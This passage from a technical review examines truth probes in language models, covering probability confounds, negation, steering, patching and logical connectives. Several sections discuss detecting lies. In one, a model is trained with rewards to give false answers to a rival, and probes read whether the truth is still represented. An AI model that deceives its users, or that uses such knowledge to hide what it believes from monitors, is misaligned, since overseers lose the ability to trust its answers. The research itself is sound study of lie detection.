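These figures predict what a probe would do if it detected log probability and nothing else. Suppose that half the statements are true and that log probabilities are normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false statements. A correlation of $r$ then gives

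$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right).$$

| Statements | Correlation of truth and log probability | AUROC of a pure probability detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | +0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish vocabulary, affirmative | +0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish vocabulary, negated | −0.89 | 0.003 |

A pure probability detector would look like an excellent truth probe on affirmative statements, but it would misclassify almost all negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The truth probes that Marks and Tegmark trained often transferred well to negated statements in the same model, which such a detector couldn't do.

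Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probability directly. They used an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, to generate passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The 10,000 passages in this "likely" set were ordinary text, such as the start of a programming question, and made no factual claims.

If truth probes detected only probable text, a probe trained on these endings should have judged factual statements about as well as truth probes do. It was accurate on affirmative Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where the two correlate negatively. Scores below chance, unlike scores at chance, suggest that the probe still detected probability in short factual statements, but that probability was misleading about truth. Truth probes do well on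 some of the same statements, so they must use other information.

The "likely" set, however, is a poor stand-in for association. The 100th most likely token will often make a passage ungrammatical or nonsensical, whereas "Paris is in Australia" is fluent. The probe trained on this set may therefore have learned to detect garbled text, and its direction could be quite different from the one for "these two names belong together". (Pushing activations along the "likely" direction also changed the model's verdicts more than Marks and Tegmark expected.) The negated statements are better evidence against association, because association, like probability, should run opposite to truth in them. But a truth probe could still be combining association with polarity, and neither experiment tests whether it tracks common belief.

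TruthfulQA partly tests whether a probe tracks common belief instead of truth, because its questions invite popular misconceptions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports that on this dataset, scoring answers along a direction in the activations beats ranking them by log probability by 38 to 52 percentage points. But the correct answers also differ from the wrong ones in style. Many are cautious, and some are "I have no comment", so a direction that favored cautious answers would also do well.

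### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made the wording of statements strange while keeping the facts the same. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, TruthfulQA, and the exam-style question sets MMLU and OpenBookQA.

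To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, they used perplexity, which corrects the probability of a text for its length:

$$\text{PPL}=P(t_1,\dots,t_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC as average perplexity rose. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher for every method and fell as perplexity increased. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a neural network and −0.64 for the model's own true-or-false answers. Across models, the neural network's slope ranged from −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

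The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardized, but they report one of −1.76, and a standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't go below −1. They also report a slope of −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, kind of probe and dataset.

Haller and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's knowledge rather than the probe, because they trained a new probe on each reworded version, so the probes didn't have to transfer. The model's own answers also got worse, which supports their explanation. But a model can encode where Paris is and still fail to recognize a misspelled "Paris". Yoda's word order also changes which word comes last, and the probes read only the last token.

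They repeated the analysis on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, and the decline was about as steep. Those correct answers show that the model knew the facts, but not that it understood the reworded questions. A better check would keep only the reworded questions that the model still answered correctly. If probes failed on those, the problem would be the probes or the choice of activations they read.

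The decline also doesn't show that probes classify text as false because it is improbable. Rewording makes both true and false statements less probable, so they could become harder to separate whether a probe tracks truth or plausibility. Translation lowered AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so improbable wording can't be the whole explanation.

Negation barely changed perplexity or the neural network's AUROC. Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe, not the model. This may be right, but a retrained probe's accuracy on negated statements alone doesn't show that the model has processed the "not".

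### Statements the model has no basis for judging

An invented city has no familiar associations and no location that people commonly believe it has. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests 16 open-weight models on true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words, and on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". It defines a statement of the invented kind as neither true nor false for a model, because the model's training supports neither the statement nor its negation.

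A probe that measured the model's degree of support should give these statements middling scores. Probes trained only on true and false statements, including difference of means and the probe by Bürger and colleagues, often scored them confidently instead, some as true and others as false. A pure association detector should have scored them all low, so association alone doesn't explain this either. However, the training data contained no information about how to treat invented names. The failure shows that a probe's score doesn't measure confidence, but it doesn't show what the probe detects.

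The study also trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and the study concludes that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But this result can arise even if the two lie at opposite ends of one axis. Put true statements at $(1,0)$, false ones at $(-1,0)$ and invented ones at $(0,h)$. Each probe has to separate one group from both of the others. With groups of equal size, the difference of means gives $(1.5,-h/2)$ for "true" and $(-1.5,-h/2)$ for "false", and the cosine between them is

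$$\frac{h^2-9}{h^2+9}.$$

This is −0.8 for $h=1$ and 0 for $h=3$. The result is good evidence for a third signal and weak evidence that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In 21 models, they retrained probes with one of these groups labeled as true, then counted how many true statements the probes no longer classified as true. True statements were the most familiar on average, as measured by next-token probability, followed by false, fictional and invented ones.

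When linear probes were retrained with the invented statements labeled as true, they stopped accepting only a small share of the true statements: fewer than 2% of those about cities, 4% of the medical ones and 8% of the word definitions. If the groups differed only in familiarity, the retrained probes should have failed, because they would have had to accept both ends of the scale and reject the middle. The activations must therefore separate true from false by more than familiarity. The original probes may still have relied on familiarity, since retraining let them switch to other features.

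Putting 100 invented statements before a question changed the models' answers much more. The median model stopped accepting just over half of the true city statements it had previously accepted, compared with 27% after fictional statements. But these figures aren't comparable with the probe results, because the added statements change the activations and new training labels don't.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applied a similar probe to conditionals of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models. It used labels like Cantwell's, under which a conditional is neither true nor false when its first clause is false. It measured the stability of a belief P by how often the score for "true" stayed above a threshold as x varied over statements the model didn't reject. The score for P alone explained less than half of the variation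 in stability. In 83% of model-topic combinations, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar scores.

The study is a rare probing experiment on conditionals, but it reveals little about how models handle "if". Under these labels, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false, so it is true when P is true and x isn't false. A weighted sum of the two clauses' truth values can pick out these cases. Any chance that x is false should lower the score, even when x is unrelated to P.

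### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how well probes transfer between truths of definition, empirical fact, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four.

The probes' transfer to fiction casts some doubt on the view that they detect propositional truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" isn't literally true, since Frodo never existed, and Dies and Maynard label such statements as neither true nor false. A probe that classifies it as true may be tracking what is commonly written, or what is true within the story.

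The probes failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, proposed an answer, and the model switched from its earlier answer to the user's. This may not be lying, because an expert's opinion is evidence. If it persuaded the model, a truth probe would be right not to flag the new answer.

The second kind reversed the usual labels. A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated this instruction. A probe for literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for compliance should have one near 1. The result was near neither value, so the instruction probably changed the activations enough that the probe's original direction no longer captured either property well. In the opposite test, a probe trained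 on these reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

By training on all the datasets together, the study recovered a general direction that did well on every one of them. This direction can't represent propositional truth, because it has to give true statements high scores in ordinary text and low scores after the instruction to be dishonest. It seems better described as representing whether a statement fits what the context calls for.

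The study also found a better way to predict transfer between two probes with directions $w_A$ and $w_B$. It weights their cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, but the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine gives equal weight to the thousands of directions along which they hardly vary, so two truth directions at nearly right angles can rank statements in much the same order.

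In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They use "plausible" to mean factually true. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one, such as "Some dogs are cats." The directions for "valid" and "true" had cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.64, while directions for two unrelated judgments were much less aligned with "valid".

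Some of this overlap comes from the method, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own verdicts, and the "valid" group therefore contained more true conclusions. If the four combinations of validity and truth were equally common, true conclusions would make up about 68% of the "valid" group and 33% of the "invalid" group. But the directions were still closely aligned when step-by-step reasoning had nearly removed the bias, so the grouping can't explain all of the overlap.

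### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that representing truth helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to also say that the Earth is flat.

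The evidence from real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the event mentions had the label "certain-false", and pairs of such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But "certain-false" marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. The killing in "No one was killed" would get this label even if the sentence is true. The figures may therefore show that denials cluster, rather than false statements.

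The toy model makes a better case. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that uses the first pair to work out which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

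$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 1 bit at $\rho=0.5$ but only about 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$, the value in the main experiments. The network still learned to separate true from false. It memorized the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, and a linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The network detects truth by comparing its learned associations with the text. In a simplified version, it adds a vector for the attribute it learned for the subject and subtracts one for the attribute in the text. It also adds a vector for the subject that belongs with the text's attribute and subtracts one for the actual subject. The four vectors cancel when the pair is correct. When it is incorrect, they are perpendicular and each has length 1, so their sum has length 2.

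The network then normalizes the activation, dividing it by its length. Suppose the activation also contains a constant component of length 1. After normalization, this component is still 1 for a correct pair but $1/\sqrt{1+4}\approx0.45$ for an incorrect one. A linear probe can now separate the two, which it couldn't do before.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may work differently, but they found that Llama-3-8B was also sensitive to earlier falsehoods. The probability of a correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. In the toy model, however, "true" just means the attribute that appears most often with the subject in training. A direction that arose this way would track what texts usually claim, which is close to common belief.

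The toy model contains no connectives, but its comparison would probably mark "Paris is not in France" as true, because the sentence still contains the matching pair "Paris" and "France". This would produce the inversion that researchers see in early layers.

Suppose a statement has two clauses, and each false clause leaves its own set of four perpendicular vectors. After normalization, the constant component is 1 when both clauses are true, 0.45 when one is false and $1/\sqrt{1+8}\approx0.33$ when both are false. The first false clause thus lowers the score almost five times as much as the second. With some noise, a probe would easily separate true conjunctions from false ones, but it would have difficulty distinguishing an "or" statement with one true clause from one with none. A similar signal, in which any false clause lowers the score, best fits the experiments on "and" and "or".

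If tracking truth helps a model predict the text that follows, it should help less for statements with "or" than for negated ones. Someone who writes "Paris is not in Australia" is probably a reliable source, so the model gains by judging the whole sentence and not just whether the names match. People who know where Paris is rarely write "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Peru", so that sentence, though true, is poor evidence that the next statement will be true.

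### When two labels always agree

More training data doesn't help distinguish two properties that agree on every example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe for one is therefore exactly the same computation as training a probe for the other, whatever the method or amount of data. On rival trials the two are opposites, so for any such probe

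$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labeled rival trials, so the comparison shows only that the true bit was still readable despite the first probe's low score. The second probe may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

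Ally-trained probes didn't always follow the prescribed answer. In a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe had an AUROC of 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a new version of its instructions and compared a probe retrained for that version with the original probe. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth, while the original had 0.986.

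Affirmative and negated city statements have the same structure as ally and rival trials. An affirmative statement is true when the city and country match, and a negated one is true when they don't. Vicidomini's probe, trained on affirmative statements, had an AUROC of 0.079 for truth on negated ones, which means it had an AUROC of 0.921 for whether the city and country matched. Adding negated statements to the training data gives truth and this match different labels, but truth and common belief still have identical labels.

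## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Marks could decode from Llama-2-13B's activations whether a prompt contained exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious bearing on what the model does. To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers change its activations while it runs and check whether its answers change.

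Researchers test whether the model uses what the probe reads by intervening on the model in three main ways. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, as in the experiment with Chicago and Toronto. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation, so that $x$ becomes $x+\alpha\theta$. Ablation disables a part of the model, for example by setting its output to zero.

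Patching inserts an activation from a real run, but that activation carries every difference between the two inputs. Steering changes one direction at a time, but a large change can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the model's response to those reveals little about how it normally works.

### Steering verdicts about Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark showed Llama-2 models two labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Let $PD^+$ be the average of this difference for true statements and $PD^-$ the average for false ones. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured the new average, $PD^-_*$. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap between false and true statements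 that this closes:

$$\text{NIE}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}$$

Suppose the average is −0.4 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If steering raises the average for false statements to +0.45, the NIE is 0.85. An NIE of 1 means the steered model favors "TRUE" for false statements as strongly as it normally does for true ones. Marks and Tegmark also tested the opposite change by subtracting the direction from the model's activations on true statements.

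The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B. The first number in each cell is for false statements pushed toward "TRUE", and the second is for true statements pushed toward "FALSE".

| Data used to find the direction | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 |
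| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

The difference of means for affirmative and negated statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on statements about vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model's later layers respond to something the two topics share.

Logistic regression did much worse, although its probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark conclude that it finds directions the model uses less, but the regression vectors were also shorter. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement in the training data gave the same probe score as the average true one. If $\delta$ is the difference of means and $\varphi$ is its angle to the probe's direction, the scaled vector has length $|\delta|\cos\varphi$. At an angle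 of 70 degrees, it would be a third as long as $\delta$ and move activations only 12% as far along $\delta$. Steering with vectors of equal length would show how much of the difference in performance is due to direction.

All the test statements were affirmative, so a direction for the association between a Spanish word and its translation might have worked as well as one for truth. The results for negated cities provide indirect evidence against this. The two city sets are equally large and balanced, so the difference of means for both together is the average of the two separate differences. If steering effects add up, at least roughly, the negated cities alone would have had NIEs of

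$$2(0.85)-0.77=0.93\quad\text{and}\quad 2(0.97)-0.90=1.04.$$

The figures for Llama-2-70B give 1.04 and 1.01. Among negated city statements, truth is negatively correlated with association and text probability, so a direction from false to true negations should point away from both. Yet it apparently pushes verdicts on affirmative statements toward "TRUE". Steering with the negated city statements alone would test this directly.

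The number comparisons are less encouraging. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary but cut the NIE for false statements in Llama-2-13B from 0.71 to 0.26, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. By the same calculation, "smaller than" alone would have had NIEs of about −0.19 and 0.27. So most of the effect of the "larger than" direction seems to have come from a component that reverses for "smaller than" and therefore can't be truth in general. In Llama-2-70B, where the two kinds of statement separate along a common direction, adding "smaller than" made almost no difference.

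### Why the "likely" direction works

The "likely" direction comes from text with probable and improbable endings and is a poor truth probe on most datasets. Yet it had NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 in Llama-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements.

The correlation between truth and plausibility can't explain the result on its own, because steering changes one activation at a time, regardless of the rest of the dataset. It would matter if the model's answers depended partly on how plausible the statements are. Relying on plausibility would give almost perfect answers here, and the two labeled examples in the prompt would support it, since the false one pairs "fruta" with "goat" and the true one pairs "carne" with "meat". If the model does this, a high NIE on this test doesn't distinguish a truth direction from a plausibility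 direction.

Marks and Tegmark leave open why a direction that classifies so poorly steers so well. Vector length may be part of the answer here too. A probe's ranking of statements depends only on its direction, but the effect of steering also depends on the vector's length. The often nonsensical endings in the "likely" data could change the activations much more than replacing France with Australia does. If the "likely" vector were three times as long as the truth vector and had a cosine of 0.25 with it, adding it would still move activations three quarters of the way from false to true along the truth vector. Used as a probe, the same direction would mostly pick up differences other than truth. Logistic regression's weak results on the "likely" data (0.05 and 0.08) would fit this explanation if its vector was much shorter.

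Repeating the experiment on negated Spanish statements, where truth and text probability correlate at −0.89, would help explain why the "likely" vector works. The vector should still push verdicts toward "TRUE" if it works by overlapping with a general truth direction, but toward "FALSE" if it strengthens an association that the model then combines with "not".

Even on the existing test, the direction from affirmative and negated cities worked better than the "likely" direction, especially for turning true into false (0.97 against 0.54). The gap was larger in Llama-2-70B (0.95 against 0.27). Plausibility therefore seems to explain only part of the steering effect.

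Other steering results are harder to interpret. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along a difference of means switched the True or False label in almost all cases for every model tested except Qwen. These rates are upper limits because they come from the combination of layer and strength that switched the most labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that steering along most domain-specific truth directions made a model slightly more truthful, while steering along the general directions made it less truthful. The general directions classified statements well in every domain, so a direction can classify statements well even if steering along it makes the model less truthful.

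### From premise to conclusion

If a model uses a truth direction when it reasons, moving its representation of one statement along that direction should change how it represents other statements that depend on that statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with pairs of premises and conclusions.

One dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions. A prompt might ask when New York has its shortest days, state that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct, and end by calling the answer "June" correct or incorrect. The other dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. To negate a premise, the researchers replaced "correct" with "incorrect". They took the probes' readings at the final "correct" or "incorrect".

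The table gives average scores for a difference-of-means probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on conclusions that followed affirmed premises.

| Premise before the conclusion | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it, called correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Supports it, called incorrect | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| None (all conclusions) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicts it, called incorrect | 0.49 | 0.23 |
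| Contradicts it, called correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Affirmed premises moved the scores a long way in the right direction. The effect was weaker but still present when the probe's training data contained no premises. The scores for the science questions were then 0.71 with a supporting premise and 0.31 with a contradicting one.

Calling a premise incorrect removed nearly all of its effect in the science questions but little of it for the pictures. After being told that "Four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description, the model still tends to represent "The children are wet" as true. The model can't be relying on its own knowledge of the picture. The probe was trained only on affirmed premises, so it may have learned to respond to how well the two sentences fit together. A more charitable explanation is that people usually deny things that are nearly right, so the picture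 may well show wet children even if the description is wrong.

The scores were also inconsistent. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random letters and compared the resulting change with the effect of the real premise. With $p(h)$ for the conclusion's score alone, $p(h;q)$ for its score after the real premise and $p(h;q')$ for its score after an irrelevant one, the error is

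$$\left|\frac{p(h;q')-p(h)}{p(h;q)-p(h)}\right|.$$

For probes trained without premises, the average was often close to 1, meaning an irrelevant premise moved the score about as much as a relevant one. Training with premises reduced the average to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The errors can go in either direction, so they partly cancel in average scores like those in the table.

Schouten and colleagues then steered Llama-2-13B by moving each affirmed premise toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, and measured the conclusion's score along the same direction. Supported conclusions scored as less likely to be true, and contradicted ones as more likely. The effect must have depended on the relation between the two statements, because simply copying the change from the premise to the conclusion would have moved both kinds of conclusion toward "false".

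This is arguably better evidence that the model uses the direction than a changed verdict is, because it shows the direction affecting an inference. But the largest change was about ten percentage points. With an affirmed premise, supported conclusions averaged 0.70 to 0.90 at the layers with the most accurate probes, compared with about 0.50 for all conclusions without a premise. The direction therefore seems to account for only part of a premise's influence.

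### How a model computes "not"

Other researchers trace what a model does with the word "not", instead of starting from a direction that a probe has found. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six base models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and one without. They checked whether the model preferred a correct ending, such as "dog", to the one that fits the affirmative prompt, such as "frog".

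Accuracy was 92% to 97% on affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% on negated ones. In 95% to 98% of pairs, however, the negation shifted the model's preference toward the ending that is correct for the negated prompt. The models had therefore processed the "not", but its effect was often too weak to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced the computation mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between token positions. They ablated it by letting a position attend only to itself and the first token in the text.

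1. Attention carries "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a linear classifier at that word could tell almost perfectly whether a negation came before it.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries the result to the end of the prompt. Ablating it there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.
3. Later layers turn this result into an answer. The parts that process each position separately, mostly between layers 17 and 25, raise the probability of suitable words.

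Around layer 17, other attention counteracts the negation by promoting words associated with the negated word. Ablating all attention at the end of the prompt from layer 17 onward raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The same method, starting at the best layer for each model, raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in all six models.

The model could use the information carried at layer 14 to suppress words related to the negated concept or to construct a new meaning for the whole phrase. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues translated the output of attention in layers 10 to 18 into the words it made more or less probable. Attention promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". In over 80% of examples, another language model judged that the promoted words included something related to the negated phrase. Words related to the original concept were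 among the most suppressed in over 30% of examples.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models do both but mostly construct. The 80% figure is generous, because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough for an example to count. The evidence for the later layers comes from a small manual check, which found interpretable features in 8 of about 20 examples. Still, both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where ablation also did the most damage, so the words probably reflect the computation that matters.

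Construction is easiest when a negation leaves few alternatives, as "not gas" does, whereas "not in Australia" leaves many. A model also doesn't need to name an alternative to judge a complete statement. The circuit for completing sentences may therefore differ from the one for judging them. The timing does match, though, since the general truth direction overtook the polarity-sensitive one between layers 12 and 16 in the assistant version of the same model.

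The early result for "not" also shows how little can be concluded from a successful probe. At layer 4, the negated word's activation contains both the word's meaning and the fact that it is negated. A weighted sum of the two isn't enough to determine whether a statement is true. The model seems to combine them about ten layers later.

### Negation in other models

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They patched and ablated individual attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 4 to 6, again near the middle of the network. Ablating random heads had almost no effect.

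What these heads do is less clear. The study scores a target word $t$ after an affirmative beginning $a$ and a negated beginning $n$:

$$\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid n).$$

The study treats a positive score as a failure to process negation, but the score should be positive if $t$ is the true ending of the affirmative sentence. For example, "Paris" should be less probable after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which gives a positive score. GPT-2's average score on sentences about capitals was 2.04, so negation made the target word considerably less probable, but the study counts every one of these sentences as a failure.

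Ablating the selected heads raised the score. If a higher score means a stronger effect of "not", which is the natural reading, the heads had been weakening that effect, much like the shortcut attention in larger models. But copying in their activations from the affirmative sentence raised the score further, although affirmative information should have lowered it by making the target word more probable. On a separate set of natural sentences, ablation changed the score only from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues probably found heads that affect negated sentences, but not a circuit that computes negation.

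GPT-2 Small may also be too weak a model for this question. Tariq, Cong and colleagues, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, found that it performed close to chance on their logical tasks, so they turned to Gemma-2-27B and used invented words. At layer 10 they found a few features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features could reverse the model's logical state. Word associations can't easily explain this result, because the words were invented.

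Steering can also add or remove a "not". In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) added or subtracted the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences while six models translated a sentence. The direction computed from English sentences alone inserted a negation in 48% to 100% of translations, depending on the model and source language, and removed one in 77% to 99%. A translation counted as a success only if it kept the rest of the sentence's content. Random directions typically had no effect. The direction seems to represent more than the word "not", because subtracting it also reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 cases where the model had expressed a Chinese negation without that word, for example as "unwilling".

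This direction represents whether a sentence is negated, not whether it is true. The experiment shows that models use polarity when translating, but it does not show how they combine polarity with a fact to judge whether a statement is true.

### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

If a probe is accurate and the model's answers aren't, the model may be failing to use what it represents. Laubrock compared the two on 748 pairs of true and false negated city statements. The prompt asked, "Is the following statement true or false?" He measured how well the probe's scores and the model's preference for "True" separated the statements, using

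$$d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}).$$

A $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, negative values mean that the order is inverted, and the maximum for this dataset is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
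| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The OLMo 2 base model's answers had an AUROC of about 0.71, and the Apertus base model's answers had one of about 0.27. Both models almost always answered "False", so these figures reflect how strongly they preferred that answer. The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their results are less reliable. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, produced nearly all the improvement. The fine-tuning data for both models included thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false.

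Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but did not use it correctly when answering. The probes provide weaker support for this than their perfect scores suggest. They were logistic regressions on activations at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. They were trained only on negated statements and tested only on negated statements with held-out pairs, so they could have scored perfectly by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the answer.

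A second probe suggests this may have happened. When Laubrock trained it on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones, its $d'$ was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. The strongest truth-related signal in the base models was apparently the match between city and country, and fine-tuning strengthened a more general direction. The base models may also have contained a weaker general direction, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did, but a probe trained only on negated statements can't show that.

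Patching between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model helps locate the change. At layer 16, copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the positions after the statement into the base model repaired the base model's answers. On a subset of 300 pairs, $d'$ rose from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. By this layer, the useful information had already reached those positions, where the model prepares its answer.

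The models differed at earlier layers. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations transferred 82% of the improvement. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement even before it has processed the question. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%. Laubrock's description of a truth that is "represented but misread" therefore suits Apertus better than OLMo 2, where the representation had improved.

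He also steered the final position along the direction separating true from false negated statements. This moved the answers of both fine-tuned models the right way by more than the control directions did, but had no clear effect on the base models. The base models' result fits either account, because steering along an unused truth signal or a signal for matching names could leave their answers unchanged.

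### Patching "and" and "or"

The closest equivalent for "and" and "or" uses symbols instead of facts about the world. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) told four models whether A and B were true, defined C as an expression such as "not A or not B", and asked for the value of C. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

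Ablation did the most damage in early layers for the stated facts, in middle layers for the expression, and in late layers for the question. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts. Patching showed that the relevant information gathered at the last token of each part of the prompt, much as information about a statement gathers at its full stop. The model also used the facts again in the middle layers, when it had to look up the values of A and B.

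Patching the tokens for the logical operators had a negligible effect, but the models may still have used them. The two prompts in the patching experiment had the same operators and differed in the value of a fact, such as whether B was true. Patching can transfer only what differs between two runs, so it couldn't have revealed how the models distinguish "and" from "or". That would require two prompts with the same facts and different operators.

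Chen and colleagues analyzed only problems that a model solved in both versions. Qwen3-8B solved 75% of the problems in both versions. Llama-3.1-8B solved 38%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The results for Qwen are more reliable.

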